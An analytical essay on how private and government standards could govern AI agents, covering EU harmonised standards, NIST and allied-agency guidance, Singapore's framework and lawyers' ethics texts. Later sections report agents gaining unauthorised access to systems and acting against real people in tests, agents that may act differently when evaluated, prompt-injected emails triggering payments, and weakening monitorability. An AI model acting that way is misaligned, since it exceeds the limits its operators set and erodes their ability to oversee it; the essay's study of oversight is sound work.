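Federal agencies may incorporate only a particular edition of a private standard. The Office of the Federal Register, which approves each incorporation, does not allow later revisions to take effect automatically, so an agency has to change its rule to adopt them. This prevents private committees from changing federal law by themselves. It also leaves old editions in force for years after engineers have moved on to newer ones.

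In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress directed agencies to prefer private standards to writing their own. The Office of Management and Budget implements the policy through Circular A-119, its circular on consensus standards. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the office. The policy saves the government the expense of duplicating technical work and spares manufacturers from making separate products for the government and other customers. It does not require an agency to regulate just because a standard exists.

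None of the state AI laws described above incorporates a framework in full, and the frameworks are probably unsuitable for incorporation. An inspector can check whether a wire is thick enough, but would struggle to check whether a company has a sound culture of risk management. Detailed technical standards for AI would be easier to enforce, and the European Union has been trying to have some written since 2023.

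### The European route and its delays

The EU's AI Act treats ranking job applicants with software as a high-risk use. Under Article 14, a company that sells such software must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding or stopping it. The act does not specify what the controls should look like. European legislators usually leave such details to harmonised standards, which private bodies write at the Commission's request.

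The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request. If they accept it, their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Critics dispute the balance of the committee's membership. The national standards bodies comment and vote on the drafts, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. The Commission then checks whether the text accurately reflects the AI Act (European Commission, *General FAQ*). If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Once a standard is cited, a high-risk system that meets it is presumed under Article 40 to meet the requirements of the act that the standard covers.

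The recruitment company may ignore the standard and show in some other way that people can oversee its software. Makers of some regulated products have less choice. Where sector law lets them avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, they can now do so only if they also apply harmonised standards, or specifications written by the Commission, that cover all the act's requirements for high-risk systems. Following a voluntary standard could therefore save them the whole cost of an outside assessment.

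The Commission cites a specific dated edition of a standard. If CEN and CENELEC revise the standard, the new edition creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission has checked and cited it. As in American federal law, this keeps unreviewed changes out of the law, but the law is just as likely to fall behind the current edition.

The standards are well behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to a timeline published by the Council of the EU. In 2025 it issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month companies were due to start complying with the high-risk rules. Even if JTC 21 had met the new deadline for every standard, the Commission would have had no time to check them, and companies no time to adapt, before the rules applied.

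The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, reported in 2024 that the work was going more slowly than participants had expected and that they often struggled to agree on which new standards to start and what each should cover. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, points out that the EU asked for standards on subjects with no established state of the art, and describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Adding more unions and consumer groups to the committee, as some critics want, would probably cause some further delay, because the committee would have to answer each new group's objections.

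In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The measures allowed publication straight after a successful public enquiry, without the usual second vote, and gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts to finish. These measures save months, but dropping the second vote also removes a minority's second chance to block a text that has not met its objections. In a separate post on the delays, Smith describes heated debates among the experts over working methods and who may take part.

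EN 18286 was the first standard to complete this process. It covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must have, and JTC 21 had argued over whether to use ISO 42001 for this purpose. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October, nearly three and a half years after the request.

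The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before the AI Act's high-risk rules were to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The legislators' reasons for the change included the late standards and the member states' delay in setting up enforcement authorities.

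A private committee's slowness therefore helped delay the law by sixteen months for systems such as recruitment software. The regulation's preamble contains no suggestion that anyone stalled on purpose, but a company that wanted to put off the rules gained from every month of argument, and companies on future committees will know that.

The Commission did not do much better. It can adopt common specifications when standards are late or inadequate, and the University of Birmingham academics favour this option for contentious subjects. But the preamble lists common specifications and official guidance among the things that were late, so there is little reason to think the Commission would do the work faster.

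### What has been written on human oversight

The Commission had not yet cited a standard devoted to human oversight when it cited EN 18286. JTC 21 covers that subject in a separate draft, EN 18229-1, along with logging and transparency. The European consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write EN 18286, notes in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that EN 18286 also addresses human oversight measures. A standard of this kind can require the recruitment company to assign responsibility for oversight and keep records of it. It is less suited to specifying how long a recruiter needs to review a rejected application or how the screen should present the software's reasons.

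The legal effect of EN 18286 is also somewhat uncertain. In a recital to its revised request, the European Commission says the Article 40 presumption covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, such as human oversight. The duty to have a quality management system, which EN 18286 addresses, is in Article 17, in a different section of the act. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that support a presumption for both sections, but it leaves the main paragraph of Article 40 unchanged. A court might well read the presumption to cover Article 17, since the Commission would be unlikely to cite a standard for no purpose, but providers can't yet be certain of this.

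Other private or semi-private texts have less force, including the codes of practice that the act provides for on matters such as labelling AI-generated content. Companies can use an approved code to help show compliance, but the preamble to the Digital Omnibus states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A practitioner body that wanted its guidance on oversight to carry that presumption in Europe would have to get it into a harmonised standard through JTC 21.

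### Private authors and paid access

Critics object that private committees end up writing the law, and that their organisations then sell copies to the people who must obey it. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of the first objection in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), when it struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Static incorporation largely avoids that objection, because a public authority can read the text before deciding to adopt it. Dynamic references are harder to defend when they create duties. The Texas and Montana references are dynamic but fairly harmless, since neither state punishes a company simply for not following a text its legislators have never seen.

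In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because a standard that the Commission has requested, supervised and cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. A builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin. Pyrite in the stone made it swell, the building cracked, and the builder sued the supplier for breach of contract. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone.

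The court also held that the standard did not determine whether the stone was of adequate quality under the contract. The presumption covers compliance with the EU legislation behind the standard, and Irish contract law had its own test. A company that meets a harmonised AI standard could therefore still lose a private lawsuit.

Once the court had called these standards part of EU law, it became harder to justify charging people to read them. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. In a later decision on medical standards, the European Commission (2024) acknowledged that the court had recognised "an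 overriding public interest" in disclosing harmonised standards.

The ruling concerns requests to the Commission for documents. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order CEN to give them away. It also does not clearly cover drafts, the stage when outsiders can still change the text. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sold the draft of EN 18286 at prices starting from 149.80 euros. Some national bodies let people read drafts online for free during the comment period, but a small company that wants a copy to work from may have to pay.

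An American appeals court reached a similar result through copyright law. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), three standards organisations, including the National Fire Protection Association, sued the same non-profit for posting their standards on its website. The court held that posting standards incorporated into law was fair use when done free of charge to inform the public. It did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

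Standards organisations reply that somebody has to pay for the work. Their experts are mostly volunteers, but they pay staff to run meetings, edit drafts and handle objections, and many organisations cover much of that expense by selling standards. To replace that income, they could charge participants more, which would drive out the unions and small companies that already struggle to take part, or accept more corporate sponsorship, which would make capture easier. Several organisations compromise by letting people read standards online for free and charging for copies that can be downloaded and searched.

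The funding argument is reasonable, but the evidence in the American case did not support it. The non-profit had been posting standards for years, and the organisations could not show that this had harmed their sales. The judges suggested the reason might be that regulators are slow to update their references, so engineers and builders buy the newer editions anyway. That explanation would not apply to EN 18286, because the edition the Commission cited is the current one. Free copies could therefore cost European bodies more than they cost the American ones, at least until the first revision.

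Public funding is the obvious alternative to selling standards. NIST gives its AI framework away because taxpayers have already paid for it, so a company using it to qualify for Texas's legal defence can read it for free, while one that prefers ISO 42001 has to buy it.

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation on standardisation to replace the one from 2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists the unclear legal status of harmonised standards and the difficulty of accessing them among the reasons for the revision. According to Adach, the proposal includes new requirements on transparency, inclusiveness and access. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open-source software and welcomes the plan. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

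On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, acted on the campaigners' complaint about secrecy in AI standard-setting by asking the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot compel the Commission to do so, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her jurisdiction. The Commission has more leverage over them because it decides which of their standards to cite.

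## Oversight: the norms drafted so far for AI agents

State laws that reward a company for following a recognised framework are useful only if one exists that fits the company's work. For AI agents, much of the detailed guidance so far has come from governments. Between January and October 2026, agencies in Singapore, the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published texts on running agents safely, while Europe's standard on human oversight remained a draft. Practitioner bodies have concentrated on narrower subjects, such as how lawyers may use AI and who is liable when it causes harm.

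### Seven parts of oversight

Suppose a firm that manages rented flats gives an agent access to its mailbox and bank account. The agent reads tenants' complaints, books repairs and pays the contractors. Overseeing the agent involves seven separate matters, and a norm could cover any one of them alone.

Under the first norm, identity, the agent should have its own login, so that the bank records the payment to the plumber as the agent's, not the manager's. Its scope of authority might be to pay contractors on an approved list, up to £300 a job. Approval before consequential actions could mean asking the manager before paying a contractor for the first time. Logging means keeping records such as the tenant's email, the invoice and the agent's reason for choosing that plumber.

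Interruption means that the manager can stop the agent halfway through a batch of twenty payments and the rest will not go out. Incident reporting means that if the agent pays a fraudster, the firm tells its bank and the software's supplier, which can warn other customers. Responsibility for the result concerns who answers for the loss. The firm might name a manager to deal with it and promise tenants that they will never pay for the agent's mistakes.

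An engineer can check in a minute whether the agent has its own login. Whether £300 is a sensible limit depends on the firm's finances and how well it knows its contractors. Contract and tort law largely determine who bears a loss. Engineers, managers and lawyers would need to work on one text to produce a complete norm, but so far they have mostly written separate ones.

### NIST's initiative and the practices for rogue agents

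NIST launched its programme on AI agents on 17 February 2026. According to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the agency would help industry develop standards and strengthen American leadership in international standards bodies. It would also support open-source protocols for agents and advance research on agents' security and identity. NIST's reasons were partly commercial, since it feared companies would be slow to adopt agents they could not trust or connect to their systems.

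NIST asked for written comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April, and planned listening sessions from April. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told its clients that the questions covered human supervision, escalation, logging and incident response. It advised them to take part early, before the resulting standards influenced procurement rules and regulators' expectations. Anyone could comment, but NIST alone decided what to do with the comments. This consultation would not meet the OMB's definition of consensus, which requires a balance of interests and a right of appeal.

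Much of NIST's work on agents since then has been preparatory. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for giving agents a strong identity foundation, and in October Booth (2026) continued the series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments due by 18 December. The same month, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Its list of future work included clarifying how developers, deployers and users share responsibility for incidents, so NIST had not yet settled even the outline of one of the seven parts.

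The most substantial American text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies use the term "super intelligence agents", but define these as systems that take actions autonomously towards a goal, which would cover the property firm's agent too. Townsend (2026) used the plainer term "AI agents" in his headline, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents with little supervision, and added that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them.

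The central definition is that of a control incident, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The agencies give an unauthorised payment as one example. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If the property firm's agent invents a payee while trying to clear a backlog, that is a control incident. If a fraudster hides an instruction to pay in an email and the agent obeys, the agencies treat the payment as instructed and therefore not a control incident, though it would probably count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Near-misses, which did no harm but could easily have become incidents, are a separate category.

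The distinction helps engineers because they would restrict the agent in one case and filter its mail in the other. It would work badly as the trigger for a duty to report, because the money is lost in both cases and the firm may need days with the logs to find out which one happened.

Under the practices on preparation, operators should limit an agent's network access to a strict list where possible, build ways to block or terminate it quickly, and run drills. They should also design their security assuming that agents will often find and exploit its weaknesses. Later practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objected that the playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies ask operators to open a channel for outsiders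 to report incidents, but because the practices are voluntary, victims cannot insist on one.

### Guidance from six security agencies

CISA and the NSA had already worked with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom on guidance for organisations that build, buy or run agents. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) starts from the position that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Many organisations had already gone beyond these limits. In its February announcement, NIST described managing email and shopping for goods as existing uses of agents.

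One of the agencies' scenarios explains much of the caution. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only when it is first switched on. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs show a trusted agent doing its normal work, so the company is slow to notice. The scenario is hypothetical, but real logs can also be complete and still mislead whoever reads them.

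The agencies' remedies are more technical than those a lawyers' committee is likely to write. They recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys, and that the organisation keep a register of agents and refuse access to any agent not on it. The system should recheck an agent's authority at each request. Agents should not be able to alter logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs.

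The agencies recommend that agents get a person's consent before taking any "high impact" action. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need consent. The second rule is more useful because an auditor may struggle to say whether a £900 payment is high impact, but can find out who decided that it was not.

The agencies acknowledge gaps in their knowledge and warn that logs can become enormous and repetitive, that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that some agents may behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Some of the agencies' recommendations are therefore sensible precautions that don't yet have much evidence behind them.

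In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the guidance to explain an incident involving an agent. It said the incident illustrated the risks of misaligned goals and unintended behaviour. Within about three months, the text was being used to judge an event after the fact, much as Judge Grimm used Sedona's search guidance. But the agency was applying its own text, so the episode is little evidence that anyone else accepts it.

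### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital development minister had already presented a framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the non-binding framework for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) was in its second version, numbered 1.5, by 20 May.

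For the revision, IMDA took comments from more than 60 companies and added case studies from several of them. The law firm Rajah & Tann wrote some of the additions, as it reported in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. The revision took four months, while Sedona needed seven years for the third edition of its Principles. IMDA could work quickly because it did not need the companies to agree with one another, but this also makes the framework weaker evidence of what opposing sides would accept than a Sedona text is.

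The January version has the clearest rules on authority and approval. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to an accountable person, department or supervising agent. IMDA suggests requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as making payments, sending communications and permanently deleting data. Approval requests should be short and clear, because a manager is unlikely to read pages of raw logs.

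IMDA also addresses the risk that the person approving an agent's actions will stop paying attention. People tend to trust a system that has been right many times, which is known as automation bias. The May version suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. A hotel manager who approved 40 orders in two minutes, including one for the wrong pool chemical, would stand out in these figures. A low override rate is ambiguous, though, since it could mean that the agent is very good or that nobody is checking.

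One of the new case studies describes how Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, applied these ideas to an agent that handles its employees' IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

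Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, according to the case study. The division by risk is plausible, but the study gives no error rate for any of the three groups, so a reader can't tell from it whether the division works.

IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, recommends enforcing approval through the system's own controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. For example, if paying a bill requires a second password, the agent cannot pay without it, even if it ignores an instruction to "always ask first". An auditor can also test whether the system enforces the password requirement.

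### Technical standards

Standards committees have covered agents as part of a larger class of systems. EN 304 223, a standard from the European telecommunications and computing standards organisation ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, a category that includes agentic systems, according to the British business publication New Business. In 2024, ISO and the IEC published technical specification 8200 on keeping automated AI systems controllable, including how a person takes over from the system. IEEE standard 7001, from 2021, sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems, including robots, so that a tester can determine which level a system reaches.

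Committees approved these texts under formal rules, so they are practitioner texts in the full sense. The IEEE standard shows that engineers can turn a vague ideal such as transparency into something a tester can measure. However, a committee writing for every autonomous system cannot say much about when an AI purchasing agent should stop and ask.

### What lawyers have written for themselves

The Sedona Conference's Working Group 13 is the practitioner body closest to the subject. By September 2025 it had four projects, according to National Law Review: a set of agreed definitions, a governance framework, a comparison of existing laws and Sedona's own AI tool. The governance framework is the most relevant to oversight because it is meant as a practical guide for organisations that deploy AI. Participants at the September meeting called it a priority. Some thought industry standards could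 fill gaps in the law, but there was also concern about creating a "cottage industry" of AI safety certificates.

The work was at an early stage. In The Sedona Conference's *Working Group 13 Midyear Meeting 2025 Agenda* (2025), only the comparison of laws clearly has a drafting team. Brainstorming groups were still working on the definitions and the governance guide, and under Sedona's procedure they may recommend publishing nothing. A single session covered agents, copyright and a proposed rule of evidence. Kenneth Withers gives eighteen months as the minimum for a commentary, so even if drafting of the guide had begun immediately after the meeting, the final text would not appear before March 2027.

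Sedona's journal has published one finished text on AI in the courts, but Sedona did not write it. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) offers guidelines for judges. Its six authors are five judges and Maura Grossman, whose 2011 study helped persuade courts to accept machine document review. They accept that judges may use AI for tasks such as research, but insist that judges check the results and make every decision themselves. The guidelines did not go through a working group, public comment or a steering committee, so a lawyer who cites them as Sedona's consensus overstates their standing. Their authority comes from the authors' reputations and the quality of the advice.

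The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI, in July 2024. Its ethics committee, which is much smaller than the body of delegates that votes on the model rules, interpreted the existing rules without writing new ones. Under the opinion, a lawyer must understand a tool's limits, check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require, and get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into some tools. Senior lawyers must set clear policies on AI for the people they supervise.

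Most of these duties call for judgment, but the opinion's advice on fees is precise. A lawyer who charges by the hour and spends fifteen minutes giving a tool the facts for a court document may bill for those fifteen minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. A client can check an invoice against this rule. The opinion is less helpful on agents, because it assumes that a tool produces a draft and a lawyer reads it before it is used. If an agent emails the other side's lawyer by itself, there may be nothing to review until the email has been sent.

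The opinion is advisory, and each state decides what binds its own lawyers. California's state bar approved practical guidance on generative AI in November 2023, which explained how existing duties applied and created no new ones. In 2026 the bar began moving towards amending the rules of professional conduct. Amendments need the approval of the state's supreme court. The bar is a public body that works under that court, so its guidance can become hard law much more directly than Sedona's. But conduct rules apply only to lawyers, so the property firm's lawyer could be disciplined for misusing an agent, but the firm could not.

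### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics with government backing, publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. In November 2019 it concluded that cryptoassets such as bitcoin could be property. The question had been uncertain because a bitcoin is neither a physical thing nor a right that a court can enforce against somebody, such as a debt, and English judges had traditionally recognised only those two kinds of personal property.

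Within weeks, a court had to decide in *AA v Persons Unknown* whether bitcoin was property. An insurer had paid hackers a ransom of about $950,000 in bitcoin to unlock a customer's computers and had traced most of the coins to an exchange. It could get the form of preservation order it wanted only if the coins were property. In December 2019, Mr Justice Bryan acknowledged that the statement was not itself law, but adopted its reasoning and granted the order. Parliament confirmed in 2025 that something can be property without fitting either traditional category.

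This is about as fast as private guidance can gain force, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The question was narrow, the judge had to decide it urgently, and the hackers did not appear to argue the other side. Senior judges had also helped write the statement, so it carried some weight before anyone cited it.

The taskforce has since consulted on a draft statement about liability for AI harms. The draft treats an AI system as having no legal personality, so a person or company must answer for what it does, mainly under the ordinary law of negligence. Like the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, it deals almost entirely with who is responsible for the result. It is unlikely to settle disputes as quickly as the 2019 statement did. A judge can simply adopt the 2019 view that bitcoin is property, but must examine what the property firm's agent did and what its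 manager saw to decide whether the firm took reasonable care.

### How checkable the texts are

The table compares the main provisions on each part of oversight. Wording is checkable if an outsider with access to the agent's settings and records could tell whether the deployer had complied. It is partly checkable if the outsider would first have to interpret a term such as "high impact".

| Part of oversight | Text | Written by | Main provision | Checkable? |
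|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Australian Signals Directorate | Governments | Own keys for each agent; no access for agents missing from the register | Yes |
| Identity | IMDA | Government | Own identity, tied to an accountable person, department or supervising agent | Yes |
| Scope of authority | IMDA | Government | No more permissions than the person who authorises the agent | Yes |
| Scope of authority | Australian Signals Directorate | Governments | Minimum access needed for the task | Partly |
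| Approval | IMDA | Government | Approval for irreversible actions, with payments and messages as examples | Mostly |
| Approval | Australian Signals Directorate | Governments | Approval before "high impact" actions, which people must define | Partly |
| Logging | Australian Signals Directorate | Governments | Readable records of tool use, which agents cannot alter | Yes |
| Interruption | NIST, NSA and CISA | Governments | Means to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly | Partly |
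| Incident reporting | NIST, NSA and CISA | Governments | Channel for outsiders' reports; notice to government | Partly |
| Responsibility | IMDA | Government | Duties divided among teams and in suppliers' contracts | Partly |
| Responsibility | ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Practitioners | Clear policies from supervising lawyers | Partly |

The provisions on identity and logging are the easiest to check, and security engineers have long dealt with both for human users. Interruption would be just as easy to test if the provision set a time limit instead of saying "rapidly," which could mean five seconds or an hour. An agent making one payment a second would make five payments in the first case and 3,600 in the second. Responsibility is harder to make precise. An outsider can confirm that a company has assigned duties on paper, but cannot tell from the document whether the person named has the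 time or authority to act.

### An agent that reads email and pays bills

The allied agencies' guidance and Singapore's framework are the two texts that deal most directly with deployers, and the property firm's agent is a fair test of both. Suppose the agent handles 150 emails and ten payments a day.

Under the allied agencies' guidance, the firm would first have to ask whether it should deploy the agent at all. Tenants' emails contain personal details, and a bank may not be able to recover a mistaken payment, so the work is sensitive and not clearly low-risk. A strict reading of the guidance would keep the agent away from the bank account. But the agencies also explain how to control high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents could never take them, and they recommend extending an agent's autonomy in stages. The firm could reasonably start by having the agent prepare payments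 for the manager to make.

If the firm later connected the agent to the bank, it would need to give the agent its own keys and issue temporary credentials for each payment. The bank connection would check the agent's authority for every payment. If the manager removed a plumber from the approved list at noon, a payment to that plumber at one o'clock would fail. The agencies also recommend separating agents by function. One agent could read the mail and another could pay, with strict controls on what passes between them. That would make it harder for a stranger's email to trigger a payment, though the reading agent could still pass on a false invoice. The manager would approve any payment the firm had classed as high impact, and the firm would record who was accountable for mistakes.

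Under Singapore's framework, the firm would begin with a risk assessment instead of a presumption against the project. It would consider the agent's access to personal data, its contact with outside systems, whether it could change records or only read them, how much freedom it had, and whether anyone could reverse its actions. Most of these factors would indicate high risk, and the firm would have to decide whether the risk remaining after its precautions was tolerable.

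On approval, IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include both of the agent's main tasks. The manager could easily approve ten payments a day, but checking 150 emails at twenty seconds each would take another 50 minutes, and by the second week the manager would probably be approving them unread. IMDA says that continuous oversight of everything an agent does becomes impractical at scale. The firm could follow Dayos and let the agent send routine replies, such as confirming a plumber's appointment, and regularly audit a sample. The manager would approve payments and any message that committed the firm to something, and the agent would be unable to change a contractor's bank details.

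A firm that followed either text would probably catch the most likely fraud, an email from a supposed plumber announcing a new account number. Neither text specifies how large a payment can be before a person must approve it, how many routine emails to audit, or whether a tenant should bear any loss. Two firms could follow the same guidance and set limits of £50 and £5,000. If the second firm lost £4,000 to a fraudster, its lawyer could truthfully say that it had followed the guidance, and the court would still have to decide whether £5,000 was a reasonable limit.

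## Workable norms: the case for practitioner-led rules on agents, tested

Government guidance on agents leaves each firm to choose figures such as a payment limit. A more useful norm, called workable here, would meet four conditions. It would be specific enough for a manager to follow without a lawyer's help, and an outsider with access to the firm's records could check whether the manager had followed it. It would still make sense after the firm switched to a newer model, and the firm would have some reason to comply, such as cheaper insurance or a better position in court.

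Suppose an association of property managers adopts a rule that no agent may pay a new bank account until a named employee has phoned the contractor to confirm the number. An auditor can compare the payments with the phone records. The rule applies whatever model the agent runs, and it saves the firm money by preventing fraud. A rule that agents must "act responsibly" is too vague to follow or check. A rule that the manager must read the agent's written reasoning before each payment is specific and checkable, but it would become useless if the next model's written reasoning no longer matched what it did.

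A workable norm can still be a bad one. For example, the same association could adopt a clear rule that tenants pay for any repair the agent books by mistake.

### The argument

The case for having practitioner bodies write norms for agents rests on six premises:

1. There is already practice worth codifying.
2. Practitioners hold the knowledge that the norms need.
3. The drafting process can keep pace with agents.
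4. An outsider can check whether a firm conforms.
5. Firms will comply.
6. The people who bear the harm have a voice in the drafting.

Premises 1 to 3 determine whether a committee can write something specific that lasts. Premises 4 and 5 cover the other two conditions of a workable norm, and premise 6 concerns whether the resulting norm is fair to outsiders. A premise may be true of one part of oversight and false of another. For example, a committee could know a lot about keeping logs and very little about whether a model is trustworthy.

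### Practice worth codifying

Several organisations learned from accidents in 2026 and published what they had changed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that agents had taken sustained action against real people during a test of their hacking ability. The institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It published the details hoping to help others who do similar work.

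Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 of the company's own transcripts (records of what a model did) for similar accidents. The company found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A committee could draw practical rules from this episode, such as keeping complete logs, searching them more widely than seems necessary, and telling everyone affected.

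Other parts of the work are much less settled. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate another agent incident for the evaluation group METR, argues that no established methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

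Codifying such methods too early could spread bad ones. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, question framing, and other problems. If a committee had copied the survey into a standard, every company that followed it would have repeated these mistakes.

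However, Cotra's doubts are mainly about what a model might try to do, and all four of Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. Anthropic or its partner had misconfigured the tests, so Claude had internet access even though it had been told it was in a simulation without any. Engineers have long known how to check whether a computer can reach the internet. Premise 1 is therefore fairly secure for ordinary controls such as access limits, but doubtful for tests of a model's intentions.

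### Knowledge inside the laboratories

People who use agents at work know things that AI developers do not, such as how many purchase orders a hotel manager can read properly in an hour. Developers have shared some of their own knowledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that agents inside these companies might go rogue. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

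Later reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider can miss. In October, three METR researchers assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

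They had read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A standards committee with only the public version would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably.

METR then obtained much wider access for two assessments published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers cannot fully check the broader assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,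 to keep information from competitors. Even with full access, readers might not have agreed, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies find it hard to share details privately with competitors, so they learn about one another's methods mainly from public documents, and independent scientists depend on the same documents. Cotra has a professional interest in such investigations, but the METR reviews support the argument. A practitioner body could write good rules for hotels and property firms without this evidence, but it would need the evidence to write rules about how developers control their most advanced models, and it has no power to demand it.

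### Drafting time and the rate of change

Anthropic estimates, from ratings by its models, that Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, under human supervision. Sedona needs at least eighteen months to produce a commentary, three times as long as that change took. The ALI spent a decade on copyright, and CEN and CENELEC needed more than three years to get their first AI standard cited.

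Even specialists struggle to predict what will change. In May 2026, AISI said people's ability to monitor AI systems was likely to decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that by December, many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than the institute had anticipated. A committee that began drafting rules from the May report would have needed to revise its assumptions before finishing a first draft.

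Using AI to write drafts would probably not save a consensus body much time, because disagreement caused the longest delays at Sedona.

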